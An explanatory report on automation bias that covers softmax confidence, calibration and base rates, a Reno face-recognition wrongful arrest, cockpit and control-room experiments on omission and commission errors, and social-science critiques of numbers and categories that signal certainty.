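# How confident machine outputs discourage human scrutiny

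## What a confidence score says and when it is a reason not to check

Automation bias is the habit of relying on an automated system's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Researchers first studied it in people who work with alarms and autopilots. Any program that gives people a percentage, a score or a label now raises the question of whether output that looks certain leads them to check less than they should.

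In the early hours of 17 September 2023, guards at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, handcuffed a delivery driver named Jason Killinger after the casino's face recognition software matched him to a man barred months earlier for sleeping on the premises. Killinger showed a valid Nevada driving licence in his own name. *Complaint* (Keyser-Cooper, 2025), the filing that opened Killinger's lawsuit against the police officer who came to the scene, quotes the officer's body camera recording: "The software came back as a 100 percent match". The officer requested a records check on Killinger's licence and the barred man's, and both came back valid. He still told his supervisor that he doubted Killinger was who he claimed to be, because the casino's "software is pretty cool" and because the man was acting suspiciously. He guessed that a contact at the licensing office had supplied Killinger with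 a second identity, and arrested him as a "John Doe". Killinger was also carrying a debit card and the casino's own player's card, both in his name, but according to Keyser-Cooper the officer never asked what other identification he had. Fingerprints taken at the jail confirmed Killinger's identity.

The complaint gives one side's account, but its quotations are time-stamped, so a court can compare them with the recording. The suit was still ongoing in October 2026, when *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026) discussed the questions it raises about training, false matches and reliance on private security systems.

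This report examines the claim that people check a confident output less and treat the confidence itself as grounds for trust. Versions of the claim appear in two literatures. Experimental psychologists count how often people miss problems because an automated aid gave no warning, and how often they follow its wrong advice. Critics of algorithmic classification argue more broadly that a category assigned by a machine looks settled, which discourages people from asking what else might be true. To judge either version, we need to know what the confidence score measures, because accepting an output unchecked is sometimes sensible.

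### How a classifier produces a percentage

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of categories. Many current ones are neural networks, programs with a great many numerical settings that engineers adjust ("train") on examples with known answers. For each new input the network computes one internal value per category. A higher value for a category means that the input looks more like the training examples of that category, relative to the others. These values can be any size, including negative, so they do not read as probabilities. Engineers usually convert them with a function called softmax. For three categories it is:

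p₁ = exp(z₁) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)]

Here z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the internal values, exp(z) is the constant e (about 2.718) raised to the power z, and p₁ is the share that goes to the first category. The other two shares have the same denominator, with exp(z₂) or exp(z₃) on top. Suppose the internal values are 4, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, and dividing each by that sum gives about 84%, 11% and 4%. (Rounding accounts for the missing point.)

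Softmax shares add up to 100% whatever the input is. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) gives the example of a model whose only categories are cat and dog, which has to label a picture of a cactus as one or the other. Adding a third category, such as rabbit, doesn't solve the problem. If the network computes values of 4, 2 and 1 for the cactus, softmax converts them to shares and the screen shows "cat, 84%". The formula has no term for "none of these". The review also describes a photograph with both a cat and a dog in it. The network may have detected strong signs of both animals, and separate scores might have been 90% for each. Softmax returns 50% for each, which a reader will probably take for uncertainty.

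Softmax also ignores the overall level of the internal values. Subtracting 10 from each one cancels out of the fraction, so −6, −8 and −9 give the same 84%, 11% and 4%. Only the gaps between the values matter, and wider gaps mean higher confidence. Doubling the original values to 8, 4 and 2 keeps their order but raises the top share from 84% to 98%. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) describes a 2019 proof that, for a common type of network, scaling up any input far enough brings the top share arbitrarily close to 100%. An input can therefore get a very high score because it is extreme, without being typical of anything.

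*GIM* (2020), which proposes a classifier that can recognise unfamiliar data, shows the problem in a network trained on three groups of points. When the network received points from a fourth group, it placed them in one of the three known groups with high confidence. It also assigned high probabilities to large regions that held no training data. Specialists already knew about this problem. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) showed that softmax probability is "a misleading confidence proxy when viewed in isolation" by listing its average for examples that networks got wrong. The paper still used this probability as its baseline method for separating right answers from wrong ones, which is reasonable because a score can rank cases usefully even when its value is inaccurate.

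Often the user never sees the percentages. Whoever runs the system sets a threshold, and the system flags a case or prints a label when the score exceeds it. With a threshold of 80%, an 84% cat and a 99.9% cat both come out as "cat", and the user doesn't see the 11% that went to "dog". Where to put the threshold depends on which errors are worse. Gray (2024), in *Speculations on Uncertainty and Humane Algorithms*, imagines an algorithm that predicts suicide attempts, where many false alarms may be annoying but a single miss is likely to be catastrophic. A designer who agrees will set the threshold low, so the label "at risk" will cover many people with modest scores, and someone who sees only the label can't tell who they are.

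Some tools give both a probability and a label. Gray entered the details of a 54-year-old woman with high blood pressure and a loud snore into BASH-GN, which calculates the risk of obstructive sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing stops and restarts during sleep. It returned 30.9% together with the words "low risk". A risk of nearly one in three is low only relative to a threshold that someone chose, and a patient who remembers only the words loses most of the information on the screen.

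### Calibration

A system is well calibrated if about 84% of the outputs it marks 84% prove right, and likewise at every other confidence level. Softmax does not guarantee this, so calibration has to be checked against the system's record.

If a system is well calibrated, about 950 of every 1,000 outputs it marks 95% will be right. If only 800 are right, the gap is 15 percentage points, and a user who expects 50 errors will get 200. Researchers have often found gaps between stated confidence and actual accuracy in neural networks.

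Calibration describes a group of outputs, so it cannot identify which individual outputs are wrong. Calibration measured on one kind of case also may not hold after a change such as a new camera or a different population. Even a perfectly calibrated system can be useless. If 1% of insurance claims are fraudulent, a program that prints "1% likely to be fraud" next to every claim is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone find the fraudulent ones.

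### Chance and missing knowledge

A probability can be middling because the outcome is a matter of chance or because the system lacks the information to predict it. Uncertainty due to chance is called aleatoric, and uncertainty due to missing knowledge is called epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) introduce both in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces the distinction to an old division in probability theory between the stable frequency of an event and a person's degree of belief in it.

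*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) uses the example of a gambler choosing among roulette wheels without knowing how each one works. Even if the gambler understood a wheel perfectly, where the ball lands would still be a matter of chance. The gambler also doesn't know which numbers an unfamiliar wheel favours, but could learn more about that by watching it for an evening.

A single percentage can hide how uncertain an estimate is. If a risk calculator has records of 10,000 patients like the one in front of the doctor, and 3,100 of them had the disease, it shows 31%. A calculator with records of only 13 such patients, 4 of whom had the disease, also shows 31%. But a standard 95% confidence interval, which gives the range of underlying rates that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 30% to 32% for the first calculator and from about 13% to 58% for the second. Gray makes the same point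 about the sleep apnoea calculator. Its 31% could come with a range of 29% to 33%, which would suggest a stable result, or 5% to 95%, which would be a reason for the doctor to leave it out of the decision.

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) explains why this happens in ordinary classifiers. Training selects one function out of the many that the data might have supported, and the system then computes a single probability distribution from that function. The distribution can express chance, but not doubt about whether training selected the right function. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* summarises the usual account of softmax outputs, which fits this explanation. On that account, the outputs can take middling values where two categories overlap, but they do not fall when the input is far from anything in the training data.

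Confusing chance with missing knowledge can hurt particular people. Gray discusses an argument by Goodman and Flaxman about loans. Some applicants in any group will default and some will not, which is chance. For a minority group with few past borrowers, there is also missing knowledge, because nobody has good figures for how often its members default. A cautious lending algorithm that has to combine both into one value will treat the lack of data as risk and refuse the loan. Because it can't return "not enough information", the refusal looks like a finding about the applicant.

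The source of a model's uncertainty matters when someone can check the output, because two outputs with the same percentage can differ in how much a check would reveal. Someone who has to act at once, with no chance of learning more, needs only the overall probability that the output is right. That is a decent reason to ignore the source in such cases, and *Epistemic Deep Learning* concedes that engineers often train models for performance and have little interest in where the uncertainty came from.

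Checking can still help when the uncertainty is due to chance, which the literature calls irreducible. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* defines this uncertainty relative to the inputs that the system received. Two men may look so alike that no number of further photographs would let software separate them reliably, yet a reviewer might tell them apart in seconds by looking at a second identity card. In machine learning, as *Machine Learning* (2025) notes, missing knowledge usually refers to the settings of the trained model. More training data would pin down those settings, but it would not supply the different kind of evidence that a human reviewer can bring in.

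### When an accurate system is usually wrong

A correct percentage can also measure something other than what the reader wants to know. Gray lists three readings of the sleep apnoea result, and a doctor would act differently on each. It could mean that 31% of patients with similar symptoms have the disorder, that the patient has it on 31% of nights, or that episodes fill 31% of the time she is asleep.

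The most common confusion of this sort concerns rare events. For example, an insurer might run 10,000 claims, 1% of them fraudulent, through a fraud detector that catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The detector correctly classifies 90 fraudulent and 9,405 honest claims, or 9,495 in all, so its accuracy is about 95%. Yet only 90 of the 585 claims it flags are fraudulent, which is 15%. Honest claims are so common that the 5% flagged by mistake far outnumber the frauds caught. A clerk who takes 95% as the chance that a flagged claim is fraudulent is badly wrong, even though the accuracy figure is correct.

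The base rate is the share of true cases in the whole pool, and it can change how likely a flag is to be right even when the detector stays the same. If the insurer first narrowed the pool to claims of which 20% were fraudulent, the same error rates would produce 1,800 correct flags and 400 wrong ones per 10,000 claims, so a flag would be right 82% of the time. Another reason headline accuracy is a poor guide is that a program that never flagged anything would be correct on about 99% of the original claims.

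This is much easier to see with counts than with percentages. For the same reason, Gray recommends that programs print "31 out of 100" instead of "31%".

When most flags are wrong, people may also make the opposite error and start ignoring them all. Gray recounts the 2015 crash on the Smiler, a rollercoaster at the British theme park Alton Towers. Its safety system erred on the side of caution and had produced many false alarms. The operators assumed the next warning was also false and bypassed it. Two cars collided, and two people needed leg amputations.

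### When checking pays

Checking takes time, and most outputs of a good system are right, so nobody should check everything. The following rule is a simple illustration, not a result from the literature. Let c be the chance that the output is right, d the chance that a check catches an error if there is one, L the loss from an error that gets through, and k the cost of the check. A person who accepts the output unchecked faces an expected loss of (1 − c) × L. A person who checks pays k for certain and still suffers the loss when the output is wrong and the check misses it, which comes to k + (1 − c) × (1 − d) × L. The check is worth making when it lowers the total, that is, when

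(1 − c) × d × L > k

If d is 0.8, L is 100 and k is 5, with L and k in the same unit, the left side is 80 × (1 − c), which exceeds 5 whenever c is below 93.75%. If the output is right 99% of the time, a check prevents an average loss of 0.8, which is less than k, so the check isn't worthwhile. If the output is right 85% of the time, the same check prevents an average loss of 12, which is more than k.

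Suppose the screen shows 99% but only 85% of such outputs are correct. A reviewer who follows the rule will reason correctly from the false score and skip a check that was worth making. Among 1,000 such outputs there will be 150 errors, of which checks would have caught 120. Those checks would have cost 5,000 and saved 12,000.

In the earlier examples too, a confidence figure can make a worthwhile check seem not worth its cost. When outputs are marked 95% but only 80% are right, a check appears to be worth 4, just under its cost, when it is really worth 16. The fraud detector's 95% accuracy figure is not overstated, but a clerk who takes it for the chance that a flag is right will also value a check at 4 and skip it. Only 15% of flags are actually right, so checking one is worth about 68. Among the claims that the detector did not flag, only about one in a thousand is fraudulent, so at these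 costs the clerk can leave them unchecked.

The rule is crude. It assumes that a check never does harm, although a tired reviewer can overturn a right answer. It depends heavily on d, which is close to zero if the reviewer can only look again at the photograph that the software has already processed. It also does not specify whose loss L measures. In Reno, another look through Killinger's wallet would have taken the officer a minute or two, but Killinger bore the consequences of not looking. An officer who considers only the consequences for himself may therefore see too little reason to check, and a more accurate percentage would not fix that incentive.

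Another reason to check sometimes, even when the rule advises against it, is that people find out what c is by checking. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the officer said he had made arrests like Killinger's up to hundreds of times. That many arrests are a long record of success only if the person making them hears about the wrong matches, but they can feel like one even if he doesn't.

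Checking less is therefore not a mistake in itself, and a count of how often people accept outputs unchecked does not show that they trust them too much. It becomes a mistake when the stated certainty exceeds the real one, or when the number measures something other than what the reviewer has to decide. The Reno match seems to be a case of the second. A percentage from face recognition software normally measures how alike two images are, and the software can rate images of two different men as exactly alike. The officer also had other evidence. The c in the rule is the chance that the output is right given everything the reviewer knows, and two valid licences in two names should have lowered it a good deal, but he used the match as a reason to doubt the licence.

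## Experiments with automated aids in cockpits and control rooms, 1983 to 2012

Pilots and control-room operators had to decide whether to act on an automatic system's output or check other instruments first. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why people were likely to make this decision badly. She wrote mainly about process industries such as power generation, where computers were taking over routine control.

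Bainbridge started from the observation that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest. The operator has to check that the automatic control is working and take over when it isn't. She cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators log the readings doesn't help much either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

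Taking over from automation is hard because skills fade without use. Operators who have spent years monitoring may correct a fault clumsily, making the process swing around its target, and then be unable to tell whether the odd readings come from the fault or from their correction. They also lack a picture of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but operators who take over in an emergency don't have that time.

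One of Bainbridge's ironies applies directly to confident outputs. A plant installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. He can't follow the computer's calculations in real time, so he can only judge whether the results look acceptable, using the same judgement the plant considered inadequate. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". Such a check fails the rule for when checking is worthwhile, because it takes time and catches almost nothing.

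She also warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. Two years later, an engine on a China Airlines jet lost power, and the autopilot compensated by lowering the left wing, which hid the problem from the crew. When they disengaged the autopilot, the aircraft rolled right and descended steeply.

Bainbridge based her paper's argument on existing studies and experience of industrial plants, and some of her examples show people refusing to rely on automation. At one automated plant she knew of, the night operators turned off the automatic control and ran the process by hand unless managers were there. In a study she cited, a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

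### Omission and commission errors

In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, working with NASA, began to count the errors that people make with automated aids. In the 1998 paper *Automation bias*, they and their colleagues defined automation bias as errors that come from using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut. A person makes an omission error by missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a writer overlooks a misspelling because the spell-checker did not underline it. A person makes a commission error by following a wrong output without checking it or despite contrary evidence, as when a writer accepts the spell-checker's wrong correction.

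*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports a simulated flight study, and Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the procedure in detail. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press one button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and others when any of four gauges moved into a red zone. The flights contained 100 such events.

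Half the students also had an automated monitoring aid, which displayed alerts and instructions in a corner of the same screen. The researchers told these students that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, but that all the other instruments were 100% accurate. The other half flew with the same map and gauges but no aid.

The aid was wrong 12 times. Six times it gave no message when something needed a response, and six times it gave a directive that the map or gauges contradicted.

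| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events where the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed, of 6 | 3.92 | not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. (Skitka gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65% in her discussion, but her own average works out to 59%.) The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong directives, although the evidence against each one was on the screen. Only one aided student followed none of the six wrong directives, and 23% followed all of them.

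The students without the aid did better, as the published abstract reports, but only on the events the aid got wrong. Over all 100 events, the aided students gave about five more correct responses, because the aid helped them so much on the 88 it got right.

On the six unannounced events, the researchers counted any button press as noticing the event, while on the other 88 the student had to press the right button. That may be partly why the unaided group did almost perfectly on the six and got only 82% of the 88 right. But the same lenient standard applied to both groups on the six, so it can't explain the gap between their miss rates of 41% and 3%.

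### Professional pilots and accountability

Because students in a psychology laboratory have little experience and nothing at stake, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots who flew "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The simulated flights included automation failures that the pilots could detect from other information, and a false warning of an engine fire. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), the researchers had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of a fire, yet virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. In interviews, the pilots maintained that they would only reduce an engine's power to idle if they had no evidence of a fire beyond such a warning.

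Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing how they had reached their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A pilot who believed the fire warning might recall other signs of fire that the simulator never showed. Pilots' accounts are therefore weak evidence of what they checked, whether given after an experiment or in an interview after a real incident.

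The researchers had also made some of the pilots accountable for their performance to see whether they would check more, but this made no significant difference. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were significantly more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* describes the same association in two experiments, one with students and the other with commercial pilots.

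The second finding is weaker evidence that accountability increases checking than it may seem. The researchers did not control how accountable participants felt, and they found the link with checking among the pilots in an analysis they ran afterwards. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, in which case an airline could not get the same benefit by holding other pilots to account.

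### Crews and training

Airliners have two pilots partly so that one can catch what the other misses. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared pairs with individuals in a study published in 2000, and Skitka's report to NASA gives the figures. In a flight simulation, 144 students worked as 48 pairs and 48 individuals, with an automated aid that failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. On average, a pair or individual missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong directives. The pairs did no better than the individuals.

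Skitka had considered beforehand that a second person might not help, because people often put in less effort when they share responsibility for a task, which psychologists call social loafing. But the researchers also gave each co-pilot 75 multiplication problems to work on during the flights, to simulate a co-pilot's other duties. The result may therefore apply more to a second person with other work than to one who only has to watch the instruments.

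The researchers also varied the training. They told one group that it could check the aid against the instruments and a second group that it must. They told a third group that it must check, and also explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The first group followed an average of 3.84 wrong directives, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59, or 43% of those it received. Only the third group's result differed significantly from the others, so the instruction to check did not significantly reduce these errors by itself.

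None of the training reduced omission errors. A likely reason is that a warning about false messages gives people something to do when a message appears, but nothing reminds them to look when the aid misses an event.

### Where attention goes

A student who followed a wrong directive in these experiments might not have looked at the gauges, or might have looked and believed the aid instead. Skitka tried to separate these explanations with written scenarios that showed readers both the gauge readings and the aid's directive.

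In the first scenario, 70 students imagined flying an aircraft when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer indicated a fire in engine 1 and recommended turning it off, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student then made 18 choices between the engines. The computer and the gauges were each right 50%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the version. Skitka scored a choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the students had no overall preference for the computer. When one source was more reliable, the great majority followed it.

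Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they don't look at the other evidence, since they weigh it sensibly when someone shows it to them. In two more scenarios, about a car and a nuclear reactor, people also showed no general preference for the computer, but they did prefer action. In the reactor scenario, the average was 0.36 when the computer called for a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. The aid in the flight simulation always recommended action, so some of the commission errors there may reflect a readiness to act more than trust in machines.

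A written scenario can't show what people do when they glance at a gauge while steering. In simulated process control experiments published in 2012, some people who made commission errors had not checked everything they needed to, which fits Skitka's explanation. Others had looked at the contradictory information but discounted it or failed to take it in.

Researchers had studied complacency, meaning poor monitoring of automation, separately from automation bias, which concerned decision aids. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed a single account of both in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), arguing that they depend heavily on where people direct their attention.

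In their account, a system's reliability and consistency, the person's own attitudes and the demands of the situation together incline the person to look elsewhere. The person then samples less of the raw information or attends to it less carefully. Usually nothing bad happens, because the system is usually right, and this strengthens the inclination. Psychologists call this learned carelessness. When the system eventually fails, the person lacks the information to notice. A missing alarm then leads to an omission error, and a wrong directive to a commission error. When people do notice a failure, their trust drops sharply and recovers slowly.

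Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency appears when other tasks compete with monitoring for people's attention. Bainbridge drew a different problem from the vigilance experiments, in which people stop noticing because so little happens. A control room can produce both problems, with long quiet periods and then too much to do at once.

Expertise offers limited protection against complacency about automation. In one study that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, pilots with about 440 flight hours detected more automation failures than nonpilots, but both groups showed complacency. In another, experienced air traffic controllers used an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the aid missed a conflict near the end of the simulation, far fewer controllers detected it than when they worked without the aid.

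Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that practice does not remove complacency and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. This is consistent with Skitka's finding that her best-trained students made fewer commission errors but still made many. People monitored a system much better when its reliability changed over time than when it stayed constant, though few employers would make an alarm less dependable to improve monitoring.

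By then researchers had found similar errors in medicine. A systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), also called *Automation bias*, examined 74 studies from several fields, focusing on computer programs that advise clinicians. Most of the research found that such programs improved performance overall. But when the advice was wrong, clinicians who received it were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than clinicians without it. This increase is relative, so if clinicians working alone got 20% of such cases wrong, clinicians given wrong advice would get about 25% wrong.

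### Is complacency an explanation?

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used complacency as their main example of a label that passes for an explanation. An investigator finds that a pilot missed a warning sign and concludes that the pilot was complacent, but the only evidence of complacency may be the missed sign. The label then explains nothing, and no observation could prove it wrong. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to break such concepts down into things they could measure. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which looks back at Bainbridge's paper, argues more broadly that human factors specialists treat variation in human performance as a liability, even though few of their own solutions would work without it.

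The same objection applies to automation bias. Mosier and Skitka's definition includes a cause, the use of automated cues as a shortcut, but their simulations mostly counted errors. The 1999 study answers part of the objection because it included a comparison group without the aid. Both groups faced the same events on the same instruments, and the group with the aid missed far more of the events that the aid did not announce. Having the aid therefore caused the extra misses, but the study does not show what the students were thinking when they made them.

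Another reply is to measure how much people check. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey gave 24 people an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated process. The researchers recorded which readings each person looked at before accepting a diagnosis, and compared these with the readings needed to verify it. Participants checked less than full verification required. Those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked especially little, though some people checked too little and still avoided the error. People who had seen the aid fail during training checked more. This method lets researchers observe complacency before any error occurs, which is much of what Dekker and Hollnagel asked for.

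Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a different objection in *Attention and complacency* (2000). They argued that someone watching several instruments should look least often at the ones that rarely go wrong, and will therefore sometimes miss a failure even when monitoring as well as possible. On their view, a person is complacent only if they look less often than the best strategy requires. Bahner and colleagues' measure does not fully answer this objection, because its standard is full verification, which may not be worth the effort.

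The figures from the 1999 study give this objection some support. A student who ignored the instruments and always followed the aid would have responded correctly to 88 of the 100 events. Students with the aid averaged 88.67 correct responses, barely more than that, while students without it averaged 83.68. If the only options were always following the aid and working without it, following it would be better.

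The unaided group's totals imply that it handled almost all of the 12 events that the aid got wrong. (This was easy where the aid announced a problem that didn't exist, because the unaided students received no false message.) A student who matched the aided group on the other 88 events and the unaided group on these 12 would have scored about 95. It isn't certain that anyone could have done this while steering. But if the aided students had ignored the gauges to use their attention better elsewhere, we would expect them to have steered better or found the work easier. They did not steer significantly better than the unaided group, and they rated the task as equally difficult and their effort as equally great. This makes it hard to see their reliance on the aid as a sensible way to save attention or effort.

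Whether it makes sense to rely on an aid also depends on how reliable it is. Parasuraman and Manzey discussed a 2007 estimate that an aid stops being useful when its reliability falls below about 70%. Other studies found that people could benefit from a less reliable aid if they also had access to the raw information, though this access helps only if they look at the information.

### Alarms without probabilities

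The aids in these simulations issued alarms and directives without a probability attached, which made them appear certain. A message about a gauge in the red zone looked the same whether it was right or wrong, so users had to decide for themselves when to doubt it. The experiments did not compare these messages with ones that gave a probability, so they don't show how much the appearance of certainty contributed to the errors.

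Some of Skitka's results suggest that it was not the whole cause. The aided students did not think the aid was infallible. On average, they estimated that its directives were correct about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Those who thought it gave more wrong directives followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none). Commission errors correlated more strongly, at 0.66, with the view that the aid allowed the student to hand over responsibility for the task, so people can evidently hand over a job to a system that they know makes mistakes.

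The crew experiment also tested something close to a less certain message by adding the word "Verify" to every directive for half of the crews. This had no effect on either kind of error. Because the word appeared every time, crews could not use it to identify the more doubtful directives, as they might use a well-calibrated probability. Even a perfect probability on every message would not prevent omission errors, which people make when the aid gives no message.

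## The critique of numbers and categories that signal certainty, 1995 to 2020

The pilots and students in the automation experiments could have checked their instruments, so researchers could treat an unchecked output as a lapse by the person who accepted it. Historians and social scientists who studied the institutions that issue numbers and categories argued that people may leave an output unchecked because it looks settled, and that institutions often want it to look that way.

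### Numbers as a defence

Theodore Porter, a historian of science, argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials adopt numerical rules when outsiders distrust them. He called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". Experts with secure standing can rely on personal judgement, but officials who face a suspicious legislature or a rival agency need decisions that seem to follow from a rule, because such decisions look impersonal and are easier to defend.

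His main American case is the Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences. A 1936 law allowed federal flood projects only if their benefits exceeded their costs. Railways, electricity companies and rival agencies disputed the Corps's figures, and over the next decades the Corps and the other agencies replaced loose estimates with detailed rules about what to count. French state engineers, an elite whose authority was more secure, also calculated costs and benefits but felt less need to commit to a fixed method. British actuaries openly resisted having one. When a parliamentary committee in 1853 wanted a standard test of a life insurance company's soundness, they answered that assessing a company required an experienced actuary's judgement.

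The apparent certainty of a number can therefore protect an official from blame even when the official doubts it. A simple calculation, which is not Porter's, shows how strong this motive can be. Suppose that an official who wrongly overrides a score gets four times as much blame as one who wrongly follows it. If c is the chance that the score is right, the expected blame is 1 − c for following it and 4 × c for overriding it. Overriding is safer for the official only when c is below 20%. An official who wants to minimize blame will therefore follow a score even if they think it has only a 30% chance of being right.

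If blame works that way in an office, more accountability could lead to less checking. Officials' behaviour would also not show that they believe the scores.

But Porter's history is also evidence against the idea that numbers stop scrutiny. The Corps's opponents were able to attack its figures because the Corps had to put them on paper. The opponents also had money, their own data and a hearing in Congress, which most people who receive an official score do not have.

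### Categories in use

Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star wrote in *Sorting Things Out* (1999) that each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another". People who design a classification argue about where to draw the lines between its categories. Once forms, databases and laws depend on the classification, its users stop seeing those arguments and treat the categories as a description of how things are.

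One of their examples is the International Classification of Diseases, which health authorities use to compile statistics on causes of death. A doctor may list diabetes, heart failure and pneumonia on an old man's death certificate. The main statistics record a single underlying cause, which coders select by rules that readers of the published table never see.

Their study of South Africa under apartheid shows how such choices can affect a person. A 1950 law required the state to assign everyone to a race. It defined a white person partly by appearance and partly by whether others generally accepted the person as white, and these tests could conflict. Sandra Laing was born in 1955 to parents whom the state classified as white. Officials reclassified her as coloured when she was ten, after her school had expelled her, and changed her back the next year, when a new law made descent decisive.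 Although only the officials' test had changed, her record gave one race at a time, as if it were a plain fact.

People did contest these classifications, and appeal boards heard their cases. But a board could only decide which race a person belonged to. It could not rule that the question had no good answer, so intense scrutiny of individual classifications left the categories unchanged.

### Ananny's three claims

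Mike Ananny, a communication scholar, applied these concerns to software in *Toward an Ethics of Algorithms* (2016). He wrote that algorithmic categories "signal certainty, discourage alternative explorations, and create coherence among disparate objects". Algorithmic certainty is a convenient name for the way a machine output appears settled to its users, whether or not it is reliable.

Ananny found his best-known example while installing Grindr, a dating app for gay and bisexual men, from the Android phone store. The store's list of "related" and "relevant" apps had Sex Offender Search at the top, an app that helps parents find registered offenders nearby. He wrote about it in the Atlantic. Boing Boing's *Why does Android marketplace link apps for gay men and apps for sex offenders?* (2011) picked up his article, which also appeared in Xtra Magazine as *The curious connection between apps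 for gay men and sex offenders*.

The store did not explain the link or show how strong it was. Ananny imagined a man who has not yet come out, even to himself, seeing the list and concluding that an objective algorithm must have found some truth in the link. He also imagined someone installing the offender search, seeing Grindr beside it and citing this as evidence that gay men are more likely to abuse children, a claim that he noted studies had repeatedly rejected. Both imagined users treat the software's output as certain because they think software is objective.

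Ananny invented these readers, and in the same article imagined others who find the link ridiculous. "Related" is also vague, and a shopper might take it to mean only that some people install both apps. The example makes it plausible that some people read certainty into such a label, but not that most do.

The claim that categories discourage alternative explorations could mean that people stop asking why an output appeared. Ananny did ask, and considered four explanations for the link between Grindr and the offender search. Many people might have installed both apps, but he thought this unlikely because their audiences differed. A human curator might have linked them. The store filed Grindr under "Social" and the offender search under "Lifestyle", and might have treated those categories as similar, but both contained many other apps. Finally, software might have matched words in the descriptions,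 but the only word the two shared was "sex", which also appeared in the description of a marine biology app.

He couldn't test any of these explanations because the companies did not publish their methods. Even a determined user could not have checked the output. People may leave such an output unchecked because they have nothing to check it against.

Discouraging exploration could also mean that people give up something they were about to do. Ananny's imagined man may decide against installing Grindr and remain isolated. An experimenter who counts wrong answers would miss this harm, because the man hasn't given a wrong answer.

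Ananny thought the link could start a useful conversation among people who recognised it as nonsense, knew roughly how such systems work and felt confident enough to argue. This suggests that the same label should discourage questions most among people who know least about its subject, which researchers could test.

The claim about coherence is different because it doesn't depend on how certain the output looks. If the store had printed "related, 12%", it would still have grouped a dating app with a register of sex offenders. Calibrating the percentage wouldn't help either, because there may be no fact about whether two apps are "related". And if the store counted how often people installed both apps, everyone who followed the link and installed the second app would make the two look more closely related.

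The police officer in Reno did something similar. Two valid licences in different names did not fit the face match, so he guessed that both belonged to one man.

### From a population to one person

Mittelstadt, Allo and colleagues quoted Ananny's sentence the same year in *The ethics of algorithms* (2016), a review of the ethical debate. They sorted the concerns into six kinds, three of which are about the quality of the evidence that algorithms produce. They cited Ananny's claim when discussing inconclusive evidence, which makes a conclusion probable without establishing it.

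Mittelstadt and colleagues began by noting that much software looks for correlations, and that people act on these without first establishing a cause. Some correlations are accidents that turn up because the software searched so many possibilities. Even a real correlation describes a population, while the action often falls on an individual. They argued that the features Ananny listed contribute to individuals being described, possibly wrongly, through simplified classes.

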